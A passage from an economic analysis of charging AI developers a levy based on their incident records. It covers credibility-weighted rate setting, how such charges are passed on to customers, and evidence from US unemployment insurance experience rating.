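estimate = Z × firm's own average + (1 − Z) × industry average

*Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, works out the weight for a simple case. Each firm has a true average number of incidents per year, and the actual number varies around it by chance, following a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of independent events). The true averages differ between firms according to a gamma distribution, which has two parameters called the shape and the rate. This "rate" has nothing to do with the tax rate. The best estimate for a firm is then

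(shape + incidents observed) / (rate + years observed)

and Z is the number of years observed divided by that number plus the rate.

Suppose developers average 2 incidents a year, and their rates follow a gamma distribution with a shape of 4 and a rate of 2. A developer that has 5 incidents in its first year gets an estimate of (4 + 5) / (2 + 1) = 3.0 incidents a year. After three such years, the estimate is (4 + 15) / (2 + 3) = 3.8. Z, the weight given to the developer's own record, rises from one third to three fifths because three years with five incidents each are harder to attribute to luck than one.

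The rate of 2 is the variance that comes from chance divided by the variance in developers' true averages. If all developers were about equally safe, the rate would be much higher, and the authority would attribute most differences in their records to chance.

A firm's own record is almost useless for estimating its risk of causing a rare disaster. If an average developer would cause a catastrophe once a century, a gamma prior with a shape of 1 and a rate of 100 gives a starting estimate of 1% a year. After three clean years the estimate is 1/103, or 0.97%, so a careful developer would get almost no reward. One catastrophe in those three years would roughly double the estimate to 1.94%, but only after the harm had happened.

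Florida makes no such gradual adjustment. New firms there pay a rate that doesn't depend on their own record. Once they qualify for an individual rate, their benefit ratio enters the formula at full weight, whatever their size. A single layoff that leads to $5,200 in benefits adds about 2.5 percentage points to the benefit ratio of a firm with 10 workers and about 0.25 points to that of a firm with 100, so a small firm's high ratio may only reflect bad luck.

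Credibility weighting would treat small developers more fairly, but it also weakens the incentive to prevent incidents. With a three-year record and a rate of 2, one more incident raises the estimate by 0.2 a year for three years, so the developer pays for only 0.6 of an incident. That fraction equals the credibility weight. For the once-a-century catastrophe, the developer would pay only about three cents per dollar of harm. An authority could multiply the charge to compensate, but that would bring back the large penalties for bad luck that the weighting was meant to avoid.

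Firms also differ in how much they do each year, so the textbook counts units of exposure instead of years. In one of its examples, a fleet has 36 vehicle-years of exposure and the chance-to-difference ratio is 10, so Z is 36 / (36 + 10), or 0.78. For AI, the unit might be a million tasks. Birch's record would then reach a high weight sooner than a startup's, and the startup's rate would stay close to the industry average.

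But a firm's size can be a poor guide to how well its record predicts later losses. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, tested the standard formula on loss records from 96 US commercial auto insurers. It gave a typical small insurer's record a weight of 0.16, while a formula fitted to small insurers alone gave 0.85, because their records had predicted later losses much better than the standard formula implied. An authority would struggle to estimate these weights for AI developers, because there are only a few large developers and a few years of incidents.

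### What the rate applies to

Revenue is relatively easy to audit, but it misses free use and models that anyone can download. The ratio of incident costs to revenue also depends on price as well as risk. If Alder halves its prices and customers run twice as many tasks, its revenue stays the same. At the same failure rate, its incidents double and so does the ratio, even though each task is as safe as before.

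Trout and colleagues want insurers to measure AI usage directly, for example by counting tokens or requests to the model. They cite an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in which an index of frontier AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. The data are too noisy for strong conclusions, according to the report, but if the trend is real, a levy based on raw incident counts would make an industry that was becoming safer look more dangerous.

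Token counts can also misstate risk, since summarizing a long report uses many tokens and risks little, while a command to delete a database uses very few. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated agent deployments at different kinds of customers. When every customer of a product paid the same price for cover, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode (one monitored run of a task), while financial deployments received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The amounts depend on the simulation's assumptions, but a single rate on all of Alder's tokens would similarly make people who summarize documents help pay for agents that handle patient records. Separate rates for different uses would reduce this problem but give developers a reason to describe risky uses as safe.

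A levy on training compute would be easier to apply across products. But a developer finishes training before it sells the model, so the levy would not rise with each extra sale. It would discourage large training runs more than risky deployments. The developer of a small model deployed carelessly in hospitals might owe less than the developer of a large one used mainly for drafting emails.

A fourth option is a lump sum. The authority could bill the developer for the $350 million in three fixed instalments. Extra sales would not raise the bill, so the developer would have less reason to cut back on safe uses. It would still have a reason to prevent another incident, which would bring another bill. But a firm whose sales collapsed would owe the same amount with less money to pay it. A charge set as a percentage of revenue would fall automatically in that case, though the fund would then recover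 less.

### Old incidents and new models

Unemployment insurance rates respond slowly to a firm's record. Florida sets each year's rate using the firm's record over the three years ending on June 30 of the previous year. Benefits the state pays in July 2026 first affect a firm's rate in January 2028, and they count until the end of 2030.

AI products change much faster than that. Trout and colleagues estimate that developing a product, deploying it and learning from its use takes about eight months for AI agents and about ten years for cars. On Florida's timetable, Alder could have replaced its clinic agent twice before the incident affected its rate. Its customers in 2030 might be paying for the failure of a model that none of them had used.

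This makes the old record a weak forecast. Morris warns that when a risk has changed, old experience can be "actively harmful" to an estimate, because it pulls the rate toward a level that may no longer apply. The proposed remedy gives recent years more weight and uses the data to estimate how quickly older years should count for less. Combined with more flexible credibility weights, this method cut prediction error on the auto insurance data by 25% compared with the standard formula. The largest insurers gained most from relying on recent years. Many AI developers have too short a history to estimate how quickly older years should lose weight.

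The lag matters less for incentives. When Alder decides whether to release an agent, it can expect a later incident to raise its bill even if it has replaced the agent by then. The delay weakens the incentive mainly if Alder heavily discounts future costs or might go out of business first. A shorter record would bring the charge closer to the incident but also make the charge more sudden. With one year of data instead of three, the $350 million incident would add 1.75% to the steady developer's rate for one year.

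Another option is to rate each model separately, so that a predecessor's record does not raise the charge for a safer successor. But Alder could then escape a bad record by retiring the model and releasing a slightly different one under a new name. Florida deals with a similar problem by transferring a business's unemployment record along with the business when it moves to another employer under common ownership or control. If the purpose of the move was to get a lower rate, the state adds two percentage points to both employers' rates for three years, and an intentional violation is a felony. A levy on AI developers would need a similar rule for subsidiaries, and probably for models built from earlier ones.

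### Rating on tests instead of incidents

An authority could avoid much of the lag by basing the rate on tests of the current system, as Trout and colleagues suggest for insurance premiums. They would measure how often a system fails and estimate how badly it can fail through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm. The resulting rate would reflect the model now on sale and could account for disasters that have never happened.

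Property insurance offers a precedent. A US rating schedule scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their ability to fight fires, based on factors such as water supply and the fire department's equipment. Insurers charge less in communities with better scores. Another schedule grades how well communities enforce building codes. To support these schedules, the report cites an estimate that adopting updated building codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. The estimate is good evidence for the codes but weaker evidence that the scores predict losses accurately.

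Tests also have to be updated as the product changes, and some AI standards already require them every quarter. Their quality depends on how much access the developer allows. Trout and colleagues suggest lower premiums for developers that allow more access. An authority could offer the same discount or make access a legal duty instead. A more basic problem is that a developer can prepare for a test to improve its score, while an incident record, if complete, reflects what happened to real users.

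The two approaches can be combined by replacing the industry average in the credibility formula with a prediction from tests. Suppose tests predict 3 incidents a year for Alder and 1 for Birch, and the rate parameter is still 2. After one clean year each, the estimates are 2.0 for Alder and 0.67 for Birch, whereas both would be 1.33 with the industry average. If a test is misleading, further years of data would gradually correct the estimate. For the once-a-century catastrophe, though, three years of data get a weight of only 3%, so the test would determine almost the whole charge.

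## Why a charge on one firm is harder to pass on than a charge on all

The common part of Alder's levy rate, which every developer pays, is simpler to analyze than the part that depends on Alder's own record. Suppose many small sellers offer an identical product for $100, and all of them must start paying $1 per unit sold. The price will settle where the amount customers want to buy, given the price they pay, equals the amount sellers want to sell, given what they keep after the charge.

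How strongly each side responds is its elasticity, the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. Suppose the elasticity is 1 for demand and 3 for supply, with both written as positive numbers. If the price rises by 75 cents, customers buy 0.75% less. Sellers keep 25 cents less per unit, so they offer 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, less. The two reductions match, so pass-through is 75%. In general,

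demand elasticity × pass-through = supply elasticity × (1 − pass-through)

and therefore

pass-through = 1 / (1 + demand elasticity / supply elasticity)

The side of the market that responds less to price bears more of the charge. If sellers can expand or shrink at a constant cost per unit, the supply elasticity is infinite and customers pay the whole charge. If sellers would keep running their existing capacity at almost any price, they bear most of the charge.

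The cost is split the same way whether the seller or its customers send the money. If customers had to send the $1, the listed price would fall by 25 cents and they would again pay 75 cents more in total. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) traces these results to Jenkin's work in the early 1870s and shows that who sends the money also makes no difference when the seller is a monopolist. A line on Alder's invoices labeled "incident levy" would not by itself shift any of the cost to customers.

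Now suppose only one of the small sellers owes the dollar. Its customers can buy the same product elsewhere at the old price, so demand for its own sales is infinitely elastic and it can pass on none of the charge. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, explains that such a firm is too small for a change in its output to move the market price. The firm can accept a lower margin, sell less or close. Real markets are less extreme. Miller, Osborne and Sheu (2014), in *Pass-Through in a Concentrated Industry*, found that cement producers passed on industry-wide cost changes in full but firm-specific ones only in part.

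### The same split in wages

Anderson and Meyer's model applies this reasoning to payroll taxes, where the firm is the buyer and the worker is the seller. Firms in one labor market compete for the same workers, so each has to offer jobs as good as the others'. The elasticity of labor supply is η_s, and the elasticity of labor demand is η_d, which is negative here because firms hire fewer people when labor costs more.

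In the simplest version, the tax is permanent and workers get nothing in return for it. If every firm's tax rises by $1 per worker and the wage changes by w, workers respond to w and firms respond to 1 + w. Supply and demand stay equal when

η_s × w = η_d × (1 + w)

which gives

w = η_d / (η_s − η_d)

With a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of −0.8, w is −0.8, so a $100 tax per worker on every firm lowers pay by $80 and raises firms' cost per worker by $20. As demand becomes more elastic relative to supply, w gets closer to −1, where workers bear the whole tax.

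If only one firm's tax rises, its wage does not change, because its workers would leave for another employer if it paid them less. The firm bears the full $100 and hires fewer people. A firm whose tax stays the same can pay lower wages when its competitors' taxes rise. Anderson and Meyer's estimates from Washington State broadly fit this pattern.

The full model has two more terms. The first, α, is the amount of pay that workers would give up for the benefits that come with an extra dollar of tax. Firms with frequent layoffs pay more UI tax, but their workers can also expect to draw more benefits. The second, β, is what a dollar of tax really costs the firm. A firm may discount a temporary increase, for example because what it pays now improves its account with the state and lowers its later rate. The effects on a firm's wage per dollar of tax then become

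own tax: −α

market-wide tax, with the firm's own tax unchanged: (β − α) × η_d / (η_s − η_d)

If α is 0.4 and β is 1, a firm whose own tax rises by a dollar can pay 40 cents less and still match other employers, because its workers value the extra benefits at 40 cents. With the same elasticities as before, a dollar of market-wide tax lowers the firm's wage by another 48 cents. When every firm's tax rises by a dollar, both effects apply and wages fall by 88 cents. If α is zero and β is 0.5, the market-wide effect is 40 cents, half as large as in the simplest version, and the firm's own tax again has no effect on its wage.

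An incident levy could include similar terms. If the money went into a fund that compensated customers, a clinic chain might pay Alder somewhat more because it expected larger payouts when Alder's agents failed. If the money went to injured patients or the general budget, customers would have no such reason to pay more, and α would be zero. β could be below 1 if the authority kept a running account for each developer.

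### Two sellers with different products

Few customers would regard Alder's agent and Birch's as identical. When products differ, a firm that raises its price loses only some of its customers, so it can pass on part of a charge that its rival does not pay.

Suppose each developer sells yearly subscriptions, counted in thousands, and demand for each follows

q_i = a − b × p_i + d × p_j

where q_i is a firm's sales, p_i is its own price and p_j is its rival's. Let a be 1,000, b be 2 and d be 1. When Alder raises its price by $1, it loses 2,000 subscriptions. Birch gains 1,000 of them, and the other 1,000 customers stop buying.

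Each firm chooses the price that maximizes its profit, given the other's price. If c_i is what it costs to supply one subscription, including any charge, profit is (p_i − c_i) × q_i and the best price is

p_i = (a + b × c_i + d × p_j) / (2b) = (1,000 + 2 × c_i + p_j) / 4

With costs of $100, both firms charge $400, sell 600,000 subscriptions and earn $180 million.

An extra dollar of cost raises a firm's best price by 50 cents, and an extra dollar on its rival's price raises it by 25 cents. If Alder alone owes $1 per subscription, then

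Alder's increase = 0.50 + 0.25 × Birch's increase

Birch's increase = 0.25 × Alder's increase

Alder's price therefore rises by 8/15 of a dollar, or $0.53, and Birch's by 2/15, or $0.13. Birch's costs have not changed, but some of Alder's customers are now coming to it, so it can charge a little more. If both firms owe the dollar, each increase equals 0.50 plus a quarter of itself, which is $0.67. For other values of b and d, the three results are

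charged firm, charged alone: 2b² / (4b² − d²)

its rival: bd / (4b² − d²)

either firm, when both owe the charge: b / (2b − d)

A charge of $15 gives round numbers:

| | No charge | $15 on Alder only | $15 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's price | $400 | $408 | $410 |
| Birch's price | $400 | $402 | $410 |
| Alder's subscriptions | 600,000 | 586,000 | 590,000 |
| Birch's subscriptions | 600,000 | 604,000 | 590,000 |
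| Alder's profit | $180.0 million | $171.7 million | $174.1 million |
| Birch's profit | $180.0 million | $182.4 million | $174.1 million |

A firm usually passes on less of a charge that it alone faces than of one that all its competitors also face, but how much less depends heavily on the model. RBB Economics notes that when firms selling an identical product compete by choosing how much to produce, the pass-through rate for a charge on one firm is the rate for a common charge divided by the number of firms. With five firms and straight-line demand, 83% of a common charge is passed on, compared with 17% of a charge on one firm. In some models of differentiated products, a single firm's pass-through falls as competitors enter, while in others it rises.

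How much firms pass on also depends on the shape of demand. The example assumes that each extra dollar on the price loses the same number of customers. If the customers who remain after each increase are less and less sensitive to price, firms pass on more, sometimes more than the whole charge. Weyl and Fabinger expect this for niche products that people value very differently, and lower pass-through for products that save every buyer about the same amount of money.

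### Passing on a charge without escaping it

In the table, Alder raises its price by $8 after a $15 charge, but its profit still falls by $8.3 million, nearly as much as the $8.8 million it pays in levy. The price increase offsets little of the levy, even though it is more than half the charge.

If neither firm had changed its price, Alder would have lost the full $9 million it paid. If only Alder adjusts, its best price is $407.50, which saves it about $0.1 million. It earns more from each remaining customer but loses almost as much from those who leave. If it could have gained much by raising its price, it would have done so before the charge. Birch's $2 price increase saves Alder another $0.6 million by sending it some customers.

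For a very small charge, the gain from Alder's own price change is negligible, a result that economists call the envelope theorem. Only the rival's increase offsets the charge. Each dollar on Birch's price brings Alder d more sales, and at its best price Alder's margin on a sale equals its total sales divided by b. The profit that Alder loses for each dollar of charge, per unit sold, is therefore

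1 − (d / b) × rival's price increase per dollar of charge

If Alder alone owes the charge, the loss is 1 − 0.5 × 0.13, or about $0.93. If both firms owe it, the loss is 1 − 0.5 × 0.67, or about $0.67. Genakos, Grey and Ritz (2020), in *Generalized Linear Competition*, derive a formula that gives the same results from the charged firm's pass-through alone:

profit lost per unit sold = 2 × (1 − pass-through)

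The formula applies whenever a firm's sales are proportional to its margin, as they are here. It has a 2 because the margin shrinks by the part of the charge that the firm does not pass on, and sales shrink in the same proportion.

Alder's customers pay $0.53 more and Alder loses $0.93, which adds up to more than the $1 the authority collects. The price was already well above the cost of supplying a subscription, so Alder loses profit whenever a customer cancels.

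Alder's incentive to prevent an incident depends on the profit it would lose. If an incident would raise Alder's own charge by $1 per subscription, avoiding it is worth about 93 cents per subscription to Alder, even though its customers would pay more than half of the charge through higher prices. If an incident at either firm would instead raise the charge by $1 for both, avoiding one would be worth only 67 cents per subscription to Alder.

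That gap widens as products become closer substitutes. Suppose b is still 2 but d is 1.8, so that 90% of the customers who leave Alder go to Birch. If only Alder is charged, it passes on 63% of the charge and loses 75 cents per unit sold. If both firms are charged, each passes on 91% and loses only 18 cents per unit. As the share of departing customers who go to the rival approaches 100%, the loss from a common charge approaches zero, while the loss from a charge on one firm approaches 67 cents.

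A safe developer can also gain from a levy. In the table, Birch earns an extra $2.4 million when only Alder pays. A firm can also gain under a rule that applies to every firm, if it owes less than its rivals. Genakos and colleagues estimate that a carbon price on US airlines would raise profits at Southwest, which has more fuel-efficient planes than its older rivals.

Anderson and Meyer, however, remark that higher experience-rated taxes give firms no incentive to reduce layoffs if firms can easily pass them on to workers or consumers. This is true when passing on the tax leaves the firm's profit unchanged. In a competitive industry with constant costs, a charge on all firms raises the price by the full amount of the charge, and every remaining firm earns what it did before. In their own model, a single firm's profit is also unchanged if α and β are both 1, because its workers accept a dollar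 less in pay for each dollar of tax and so cost the firm no more than before.

High pass-through does not remove a monopolist's incentive to avoid the charge. Weyl and Fabinger show that a monopolist loses a full dollar of profit per unit sold for each dollar of a small charge, however much it passes on. If the elasticity of demand is always 2, a monopolist with a constant cost per unit raises its price by $2 for every $1 of charge and still loses the dollar. The formula from Genakos and colleagues would wrongly imply a gain here, because sales are not proportional to the margin with this kind of demand. High pass-through therefore removes the incentive when it comes from competitors raising their prices too, but not when it comes only from the shape of the firm's own demand.

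A profit-maximizing firm would already have charged more to customers who would buy the same amount at any price. It could therefore pass a new charge on to them only if something had been holding the price down, such as a contract that sets the price at cost plus a fixed margin. If the contract counts the levy as a cost, the customer repays all of it and the developer has no financial reason to keep its levy rate low.

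### A percentage of revenue

The charges in this example are set in dollars per subscription, while Alder's levy was a percentage of revenue. A revenue levy is harder to pass on when each customer costs little to supply.

If Alder alone has to pay 1.5% of its revenue, or about $6 per subscription, it keeps 98.5% of each price and still spends $100 to supply each subscription. Its profit is the same as if it kept the whole price, spent $101.52 ($100 / 0.985) on supply, and then paid 1.5% of the resulting profit. Paying a fixed share of profit does not change which price is most profitable. Only the extra $1.52 acts like a charge per unit, so Alder raises its price by 8/15 of that, or $0.81.

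Customers therefore pay about 14 cents more for each dollar of levy, compared with 53 cents under a per-unit charge. Alder's profit falls by about 98 cents for each dollar it pays. As a rough rule, for small rates,

pass-through of a revenue levy = per-unit pass-through × (cost of supplying a unit / price)

If supplying a subscription cost half its price, the figure would be about 27%. In a perfectly competitive market, where price equals the cost of the last unit, the two kinds of charge have the same effect.

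### A bill that does not depend on sales

If the authority instead charged Alder a lump sum of $9 million, every price Alder might choose would earn it $9 million less, so the most profitable price would still be $400. Alder would still sell 600,000 subscriptions and would make a profit of $171 million. Each dollar of the lump sum would reduce its profit by a full dollar, compared with 93 cents under the per-unit charge.

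The UI tax is close to a fixed fee for each job, so every new hire adds another payment. That means it is not a lump sum in this sense, although Guo calls it a lump-sum tax on workers. The developer would likewise treat a fixed annual fee for each customer as a charge per unit.

A lump sum can still drive a firm out of the market. Suppose Alder also spends $175 million a year developing and testing its agent, which leaves $5 million before the charge. If it owes the $9 million only while it sells the agent, it will do better to withdraw the agent. With the same demand and no competitor, Birch would then raise its price from $400 to $550, and total subscriptions would fall from 1.2 million to 675,000. If Alder owes the money for a past incident whether or not it stays, it will do better to stay, because it would lose $4 million rather than $9 million.

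A company deciding whether to enter the market considers the charges it might face later. If it expects a 10% chance each year of an incident that leads to a $90 million bill, that averages $9 million a year. It will enter only if it expects to earn more than that after its other costs. Lump-sum charges can therefore raise prices in the long run by keeping firms out.

Per-unit charges can also change the number of firms, usually by lowering profits so that some firms leave. But Anderson, de Palma and Kreider (2001), in *Tax Incidence in Differentiated Product Oligopoly*, find that firms can pass on more than 100% of a tax on all firms and earn higher profits as a result, which attracts new competitors. According to RBB Economics, this requires demand to become much less sensitive to price as the price rises.

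The charge's effect on investment depends on the firm's access to money. A firm that can borrow freely will make any investment that pays for itself, regardless of what it owes for past incidents. A firm short of cash may have to postpone a new model or cut its testing budget. Guo finds that firms with a single location were more likely than larger ones to reduce hiring when unemployment insurance taxes rose, which suggests that a shortage of cash affects how firms respond.

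Some firms may also pass on a lump sum by spreading it over their expected sales. RBB Economics cites a 1995 survey in which about 70% of 600 US manufacturers based prices on their full costs, including fixed ones, though a later study left open whether this best explains how firms set prices. If Alder spread its $9 million bill over 600,000 subscriptions, it would charge $415. If Birch stayed at $400, Alder would earn $170.6 million, slightly less than the $171 million it would earn by leaving the bill out of its price. But Birch's best response would be to raise its price to $403.75, and Alder would then earn $171.7 million. Genakos and colleagues describe a model in which firms include past costs in their prices because doing so softens competition between them.

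## Who paid the firm-specific part of unemployment insurance taxes

When firms compete for the same workers, a tax on one firm should barely affect its workers' pay, while a tax on all of them should lower pay across the market. Economists have tested this using the UI tax in Washington State, Florida and a group of 17 states. The Washington evidence suggests that workers bore more of an industry-wide tax than of an extra tax on their own firm. In Florida and the 17 states, firms that faced a higher tax mostly left pay unchanged and hired fewer people.

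### Washington State in 1985

In 1984, every employer in Washington paid 3.3% of the first $12,000 of each worker's annual wages, or $396 for a worker who earned at least that much. Congress required states to have a top rate of at least 5.4% by 1985. Charging every employer 5.4% would have raised far more than Washington needed, so the state went back to experience rating, which sets each firm's rate by its layoff record. In 1985, rates ranged from 2.5% to 5.4% of the first $10,000. For the same worker, firms with the best records now owed $250, 37% less than before, and those with the worst owed $540, or 36% more.

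The new rates depended on layoffs before July 1984, so firms could not change them afterward. Anderson and Meyer took a 10% random sample of the state's workers and compared earnings in the second half of 1984 with the second half of 1985 for those who stayed at the same firm. They estimated how pay responded to the firm's own tax and to the average tax in its industry. They used the industry as a proxy for the market in which the firm competes for workers. Because the exact boundaries of that market are unclear, they tried broad, medium and narrow definitions of industry.

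The table gives the change in pay for each extra dollar of tax, with standard errors in parentheses. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. An estimate of −$1.00 would mean workers bore the whole tax.

| Definition of the industry | Industry-average tax | Firm's own tax |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | −$2.16 (0.88) | −$0.72 (0.45) |
| Medium (about 150 industries) | −$1.43 (1.19) | −$0.63 (0.40) |
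| Narrow | −$2.88 (0.86) | −$0.31 (0.34) |

In every row, pay fell more with the industry's tax than with the firm's own. The effect of the firm's own tax was also smallest in the narrow industries, which probably come closest to real labor markets. Anderson and Meyer suggest that when industries are defined too broadly, a firm's own tax partly reflects the taxes of its true competitors, so part of the effect they share looks firm-specific. If that is right, 31 cents is a better estimate than 72.

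These estimates are very imprecise. For the medium industries, the range within two standard errors of the firm's own effect runs from a fall of $1.44 to a rise of 17 cents, which includes both full pass-through and none. The industry effects look too large, because competition should not lower pay by more than the tax. One possible cause is that pay was growing faster for well-paid workers, whose tax is small relative to their earnings, but Anderson and Meyer doubt that this matters much over a single year.

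The pattern also depends on which workers the analysis includes. Anderson and Meyer left out people whose earnings changed by more than about half, because many of those changes probably came from recording errors or layoffs missing from the data. Including them reversed the result for medium industries, to 69 cents for the industry's tax and $1.17 for the firm's own. A method that gives extreme values less influence restored the original order, with 95 cents and 51 cents respectively. Anderson and Meyer say their standard errors are too large to support strong conclusions.

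Anderson and Meyer's first study of the subject, which covered firms in several states, supports the same conclusion. It followed yearly changes in pay and employment at the same firms, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms. But layoffs raise a firm's tax rate, so a firm in trouble tends to have both a higher tax and fewer jobs. Johnston points out that following the same firms over time does not remove this problem, because a firm's tax still rises around the time it is in trouble.

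### Florida firms near the ceiling

Johnston used the ceiling in Florida's tax formula to separate the effect of the tax from the effect of a firm's troubles. A firm's tax rate rises with its benefit ratio only until the rate reaches 5.4%. Firms with worse records are usually more troubled on either side of the ceiling, but they pay a higher rate only below it. If the tax itself reduces hiring, hiring should fall as records worsen, then stop falling or fall more slowly once the rate reaches the ceiling. Economists call this method a regression kink design.

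The data cover all legal employment in Florida from 2003 to 2012 and include about 270,000 yearly records of firms near the ceiling. Johnston found the expected bend. One extra percentage point of tax, or $70 per worker, cut hiring by 2.8% and employment by 1.5%. A firm with 100 workers that normally hires 47 people a year would owe $7,000 more, hire about 1.3 fewer people and end up with 1.5 fewer jobs. A version of the analysis that also used small yearly shifts in the formula gave a larger drop in employment, 2.4%. The tax had no detectable effect on how many firms closed.

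Several checks support the result. Johnston tested 450 other points along the scale for a similar bend, and only one showed a larger fall in hiring. Hiring from three years earlier showed no bend. Firms did not bunch on the favorable side of the ceiling, which would have been difficult because they cannot control how long former workers draw benefits. A different method, which also covered firms far from the ceiling, gave employment losses of 1.2% to 1.3% in both Florida and Missouri.

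The wage evidence is weaker than it first appears. Johnston estimates that a one-point tax increase changed average earnings by +0.1%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and describes the effect as a precise zero. But if firms had taken the whole $70 out of wages, a typical worker's yearly pay would have fallen by only about 0.3%, which is right at the edge of the range that the data allow.

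The fall in hiring is better evidence that the firms bore a real cost. If a firm had recovered the full $70 from its workers, its labor costs would not have risen, and it would have had little reason to employ fewer people unless the lower pay deterred applicants. Hiring returned to normal once the tax changed, but firms did not hire extra people to make up for the earlier shortfall.

### High-layoff employers after the recession

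Guo studied a larger tax change. The recession of 2007 to 2009 emptied the unemployment funds of 36 states. Some legislatures then raised UI taxes to refill them, while others, including California's, did not, despite similar needs. Guo compared nine states that raised the maximum tax by an average of $378 per worker between 2009 and 2011 with eight that hardly changed it (counting the District of Columbia as a state).

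A higher maximum matters mainly to employers already close to it. The main sample is therefore about 29,500 employers with 20 to 500 workers that had each laid off at least a third of their workforce in 2006 and 2007, and at least a third again by mid-2009.

For every $100 added to the maximum tax, yearly employment growth at these employers was 0.43 percentage points lower by the last quarter of the year. In Indiana, where the maximum rose by about $500, that comes to 2.2 points. Growth was lower because employers hired fewer people, not because they let more go. The effect built up over time, with growth about 2 points lower by the end of the first year and 4 points lower after the second.

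The states that raised taxes might have had different economies from those that did not. Guo therefore added employers with so few layoffs that the increases barely affected them, and measured how much worse high-layoff employers did than their low-layoff neighbors. This "triple-difference" estimate is larger, at 0.74 points per $100.

Part of the 0.74-point gap comes from low-layoff employers in the tax-raising states, which grew 0.28 points faster per $100 than similar employers elsewhere. The high-layoff employers' own shortfall was therefore about 0.46 points. Guo uses the low-layoff group to remove local conditions that affected all employers. But low-layoff employers may have hired some of the people whom high-layoff employers turned away. In that case, the 0.74 would add one group's gain to the other's loss and overstate the number of jobs lost across the state. Such a shift of jobs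 between firms would also fit Anderson and Meyer's findings.

Average earnings did not fall in the triple-difference comparison. Guo calculates that a $100 tax increase is about 0.31% of average annual pay at the high-layoff employers, so full pass-through to wages would have lowered earnings by about that much. The estimate for the last quarter was a rise of 0.22%, with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, so a 0.31% drop is well outside the likely range. This is stronger evidence against full pass-through than the Florida results, though some employers in the sample would have faced an increase of less than $100.

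Low-paid workers may have borne more. Guo followed 549,000 people who earned between $5,000 and $24,000 in 2009. In the first quarter after a tax increase, each $100 of tax lowered their earnings growth by 0.63 percentage points, or about $30, since 1% of their quarterly earnings was $48. The effect did not last beyond the first year. The losses could have been as large as 1% in the first quarter and 0.9% in the third, which together would be about $90 of every $100. That upper limit is three times the first-quarter estimate. The records show total earnings, not hourly pay, so some of the loss may have come from shorter hours.

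### Why the firms cut hiring so much

Johnston's estimates imply an elasticity of about 4, meaning that a 1% increase in the cost of labor reduced employment by roughly 4%. Guo's imply 1.1 or 2.4, depending on the measure, while Anderson and Meyer's earlier study gave 2.2 to 2.3. Other temporary or firm-specific tax changes have produced similar results. Johnston cites an elasticity close to 4 from a French program that briefly cut payroll taxes on new hires, and Guo cites estimates of 2.9 to 4.2 from tax increases on particular firms in Finland.

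These figures are high for labor demand. In a study by Beaudry, Green and Sand that Johnston cites, the elasticity was 0.3 when wages rose across a whole city and 1 when they rose in one industry in that city. An increase at a single firm is narrower still, so a larger response is unsurprising.

#### A fee for each worker

The tax is also close to a fixed fee for each job, so an employer can save money by employing fewer people for longer hours. This would not help if the tax applied to all wages. Using a calibrated model, Johnston estimates that the per-job form of the tax explains about half of the unusually large response.

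The taxable limit also starts again with each new employee. Suppose an employer pays 5% on the first $10,000 of each employee's annual wages and hires someone in October at $3,000 a month. It owes $450 on the $9,000 in wages paid by December, and then up to $500 more in the new year. It owes no more tax on its existing staff until January, because their wages passed the limit months earlier. Guo suggests that this could explain why hiring fell in the last quarter of the year as well as the first.

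If firms react mainly to the fee per worker, low-wage firms should react most, because the fee is a larger share of their costs. In Florida, low-wage firms' response was about four times that of high-wage firms. But Guo found little difference in hiring between employers whose typical worker earned less than $6,000 a quarter and the rest. An early version of Guo's paper, from March 2023, listed low-earning workers among those whose employment fell most. Relative to low-layoff employers, however, low-paid hiring fell by about the same proportion as all hiring. Later versions emphasize young workers and single-site firms.

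Differences between the samples may explain some of the disagreement. Guo left out shops, hotels and restaurants because their high turnover makes it hard to tell which of them pay high rates. Those businesses employ many of the lowest-paid workers. Guo reports that including them does not change the main results, but does not say whether it changes this one.

#### A shortage of cash

A firm short of cash may have to leave a job empty to pay an unexpected tax bill. To test this, Johnston split the Florida firms by period and by how much cash companies in their industry held per employee. The table shows the effect of one extra percentage point of tax, with standard errors.

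| Florida firms | Change in hiring, as % of workforce | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007, mostly expansion | 0.0 (0.4) | −0.9% (1.8) |
| 2008–2012, recession and after | −1.4 (0.3) | −2.2% (1.5) |
| Industries with more cash | −1.5 (0.3) | −1.0% (0.6) |
| Industries with less cash | −2.6 (0.5) | −3.7% (0.9) |

The tax had no visible effect on hiring before the recession and a clear effect afterwards. The employment figures for the two periods are too imprecise to tell apart, but the gap in employment between cash-rich and cash-poor industries is unlikely to be due to chance. The cash measure is crude because it uses industry averages, which are a poor guide to any particular small firm. Johnston argues that this imprecision makes the difference between industries look smaller than it is.

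Florida firms learn their new tax rate around the start of the year and pay about two-thirds of the annual tax in April. Hiring hardly changed in the first quarter and fell in the second and third, when most of the money was due. A firm that planned ahead and had cash to spare would have no reason to wait until the tax was due before cutting hiring. Johnston takes this as a sign that paying the tax used up cash that firms would have spent on new staff. Managers may also have given the tax no thought until they had to pay it, since those Johnston spoke to spent most of their time on urgent daily problems.

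Guo's comparison by type of firm is probably the most useful for thinking about AI developers. At employers with a single location, a $100 increase lowered the share of new hires in the workforce by 0.23 points in the first quarter, 0.22 in the third and 0.41 in the last. Employers with several locations hardly reacted, even though they could have moved hiring to sites in other states. This fits the idea that they could draw on money from elsewhere in the company. Firms less than 20 years old also cut hiring more than older ones, though the difference was smaller.

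Single-site firms differ from larger companies in other ways, such as how they plan and how far ahead they hire. But if cash is the explanation, a developer with billions in reserve would cut back much less in response to a levy than the typical firm in these studies. A startup that depends on its next round of investment might behave more like the single-site firms.

### A charge on one firm or a charge that won't last

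Anderson and Meyer's point estimates show some effect of a firm's own tax on its workers' pay, while Johnston found none. Johnston attributes the difference to the tax changes in Washington being largely permanent. Construction firms there could expect to keep paying more and insurance firms to keep paying less, so they had reason to adjust wages. In Florida, a firm's rate might be back down in three years, and the firm learned of a change only about a month before it took effect, which left little time to adjust pay.

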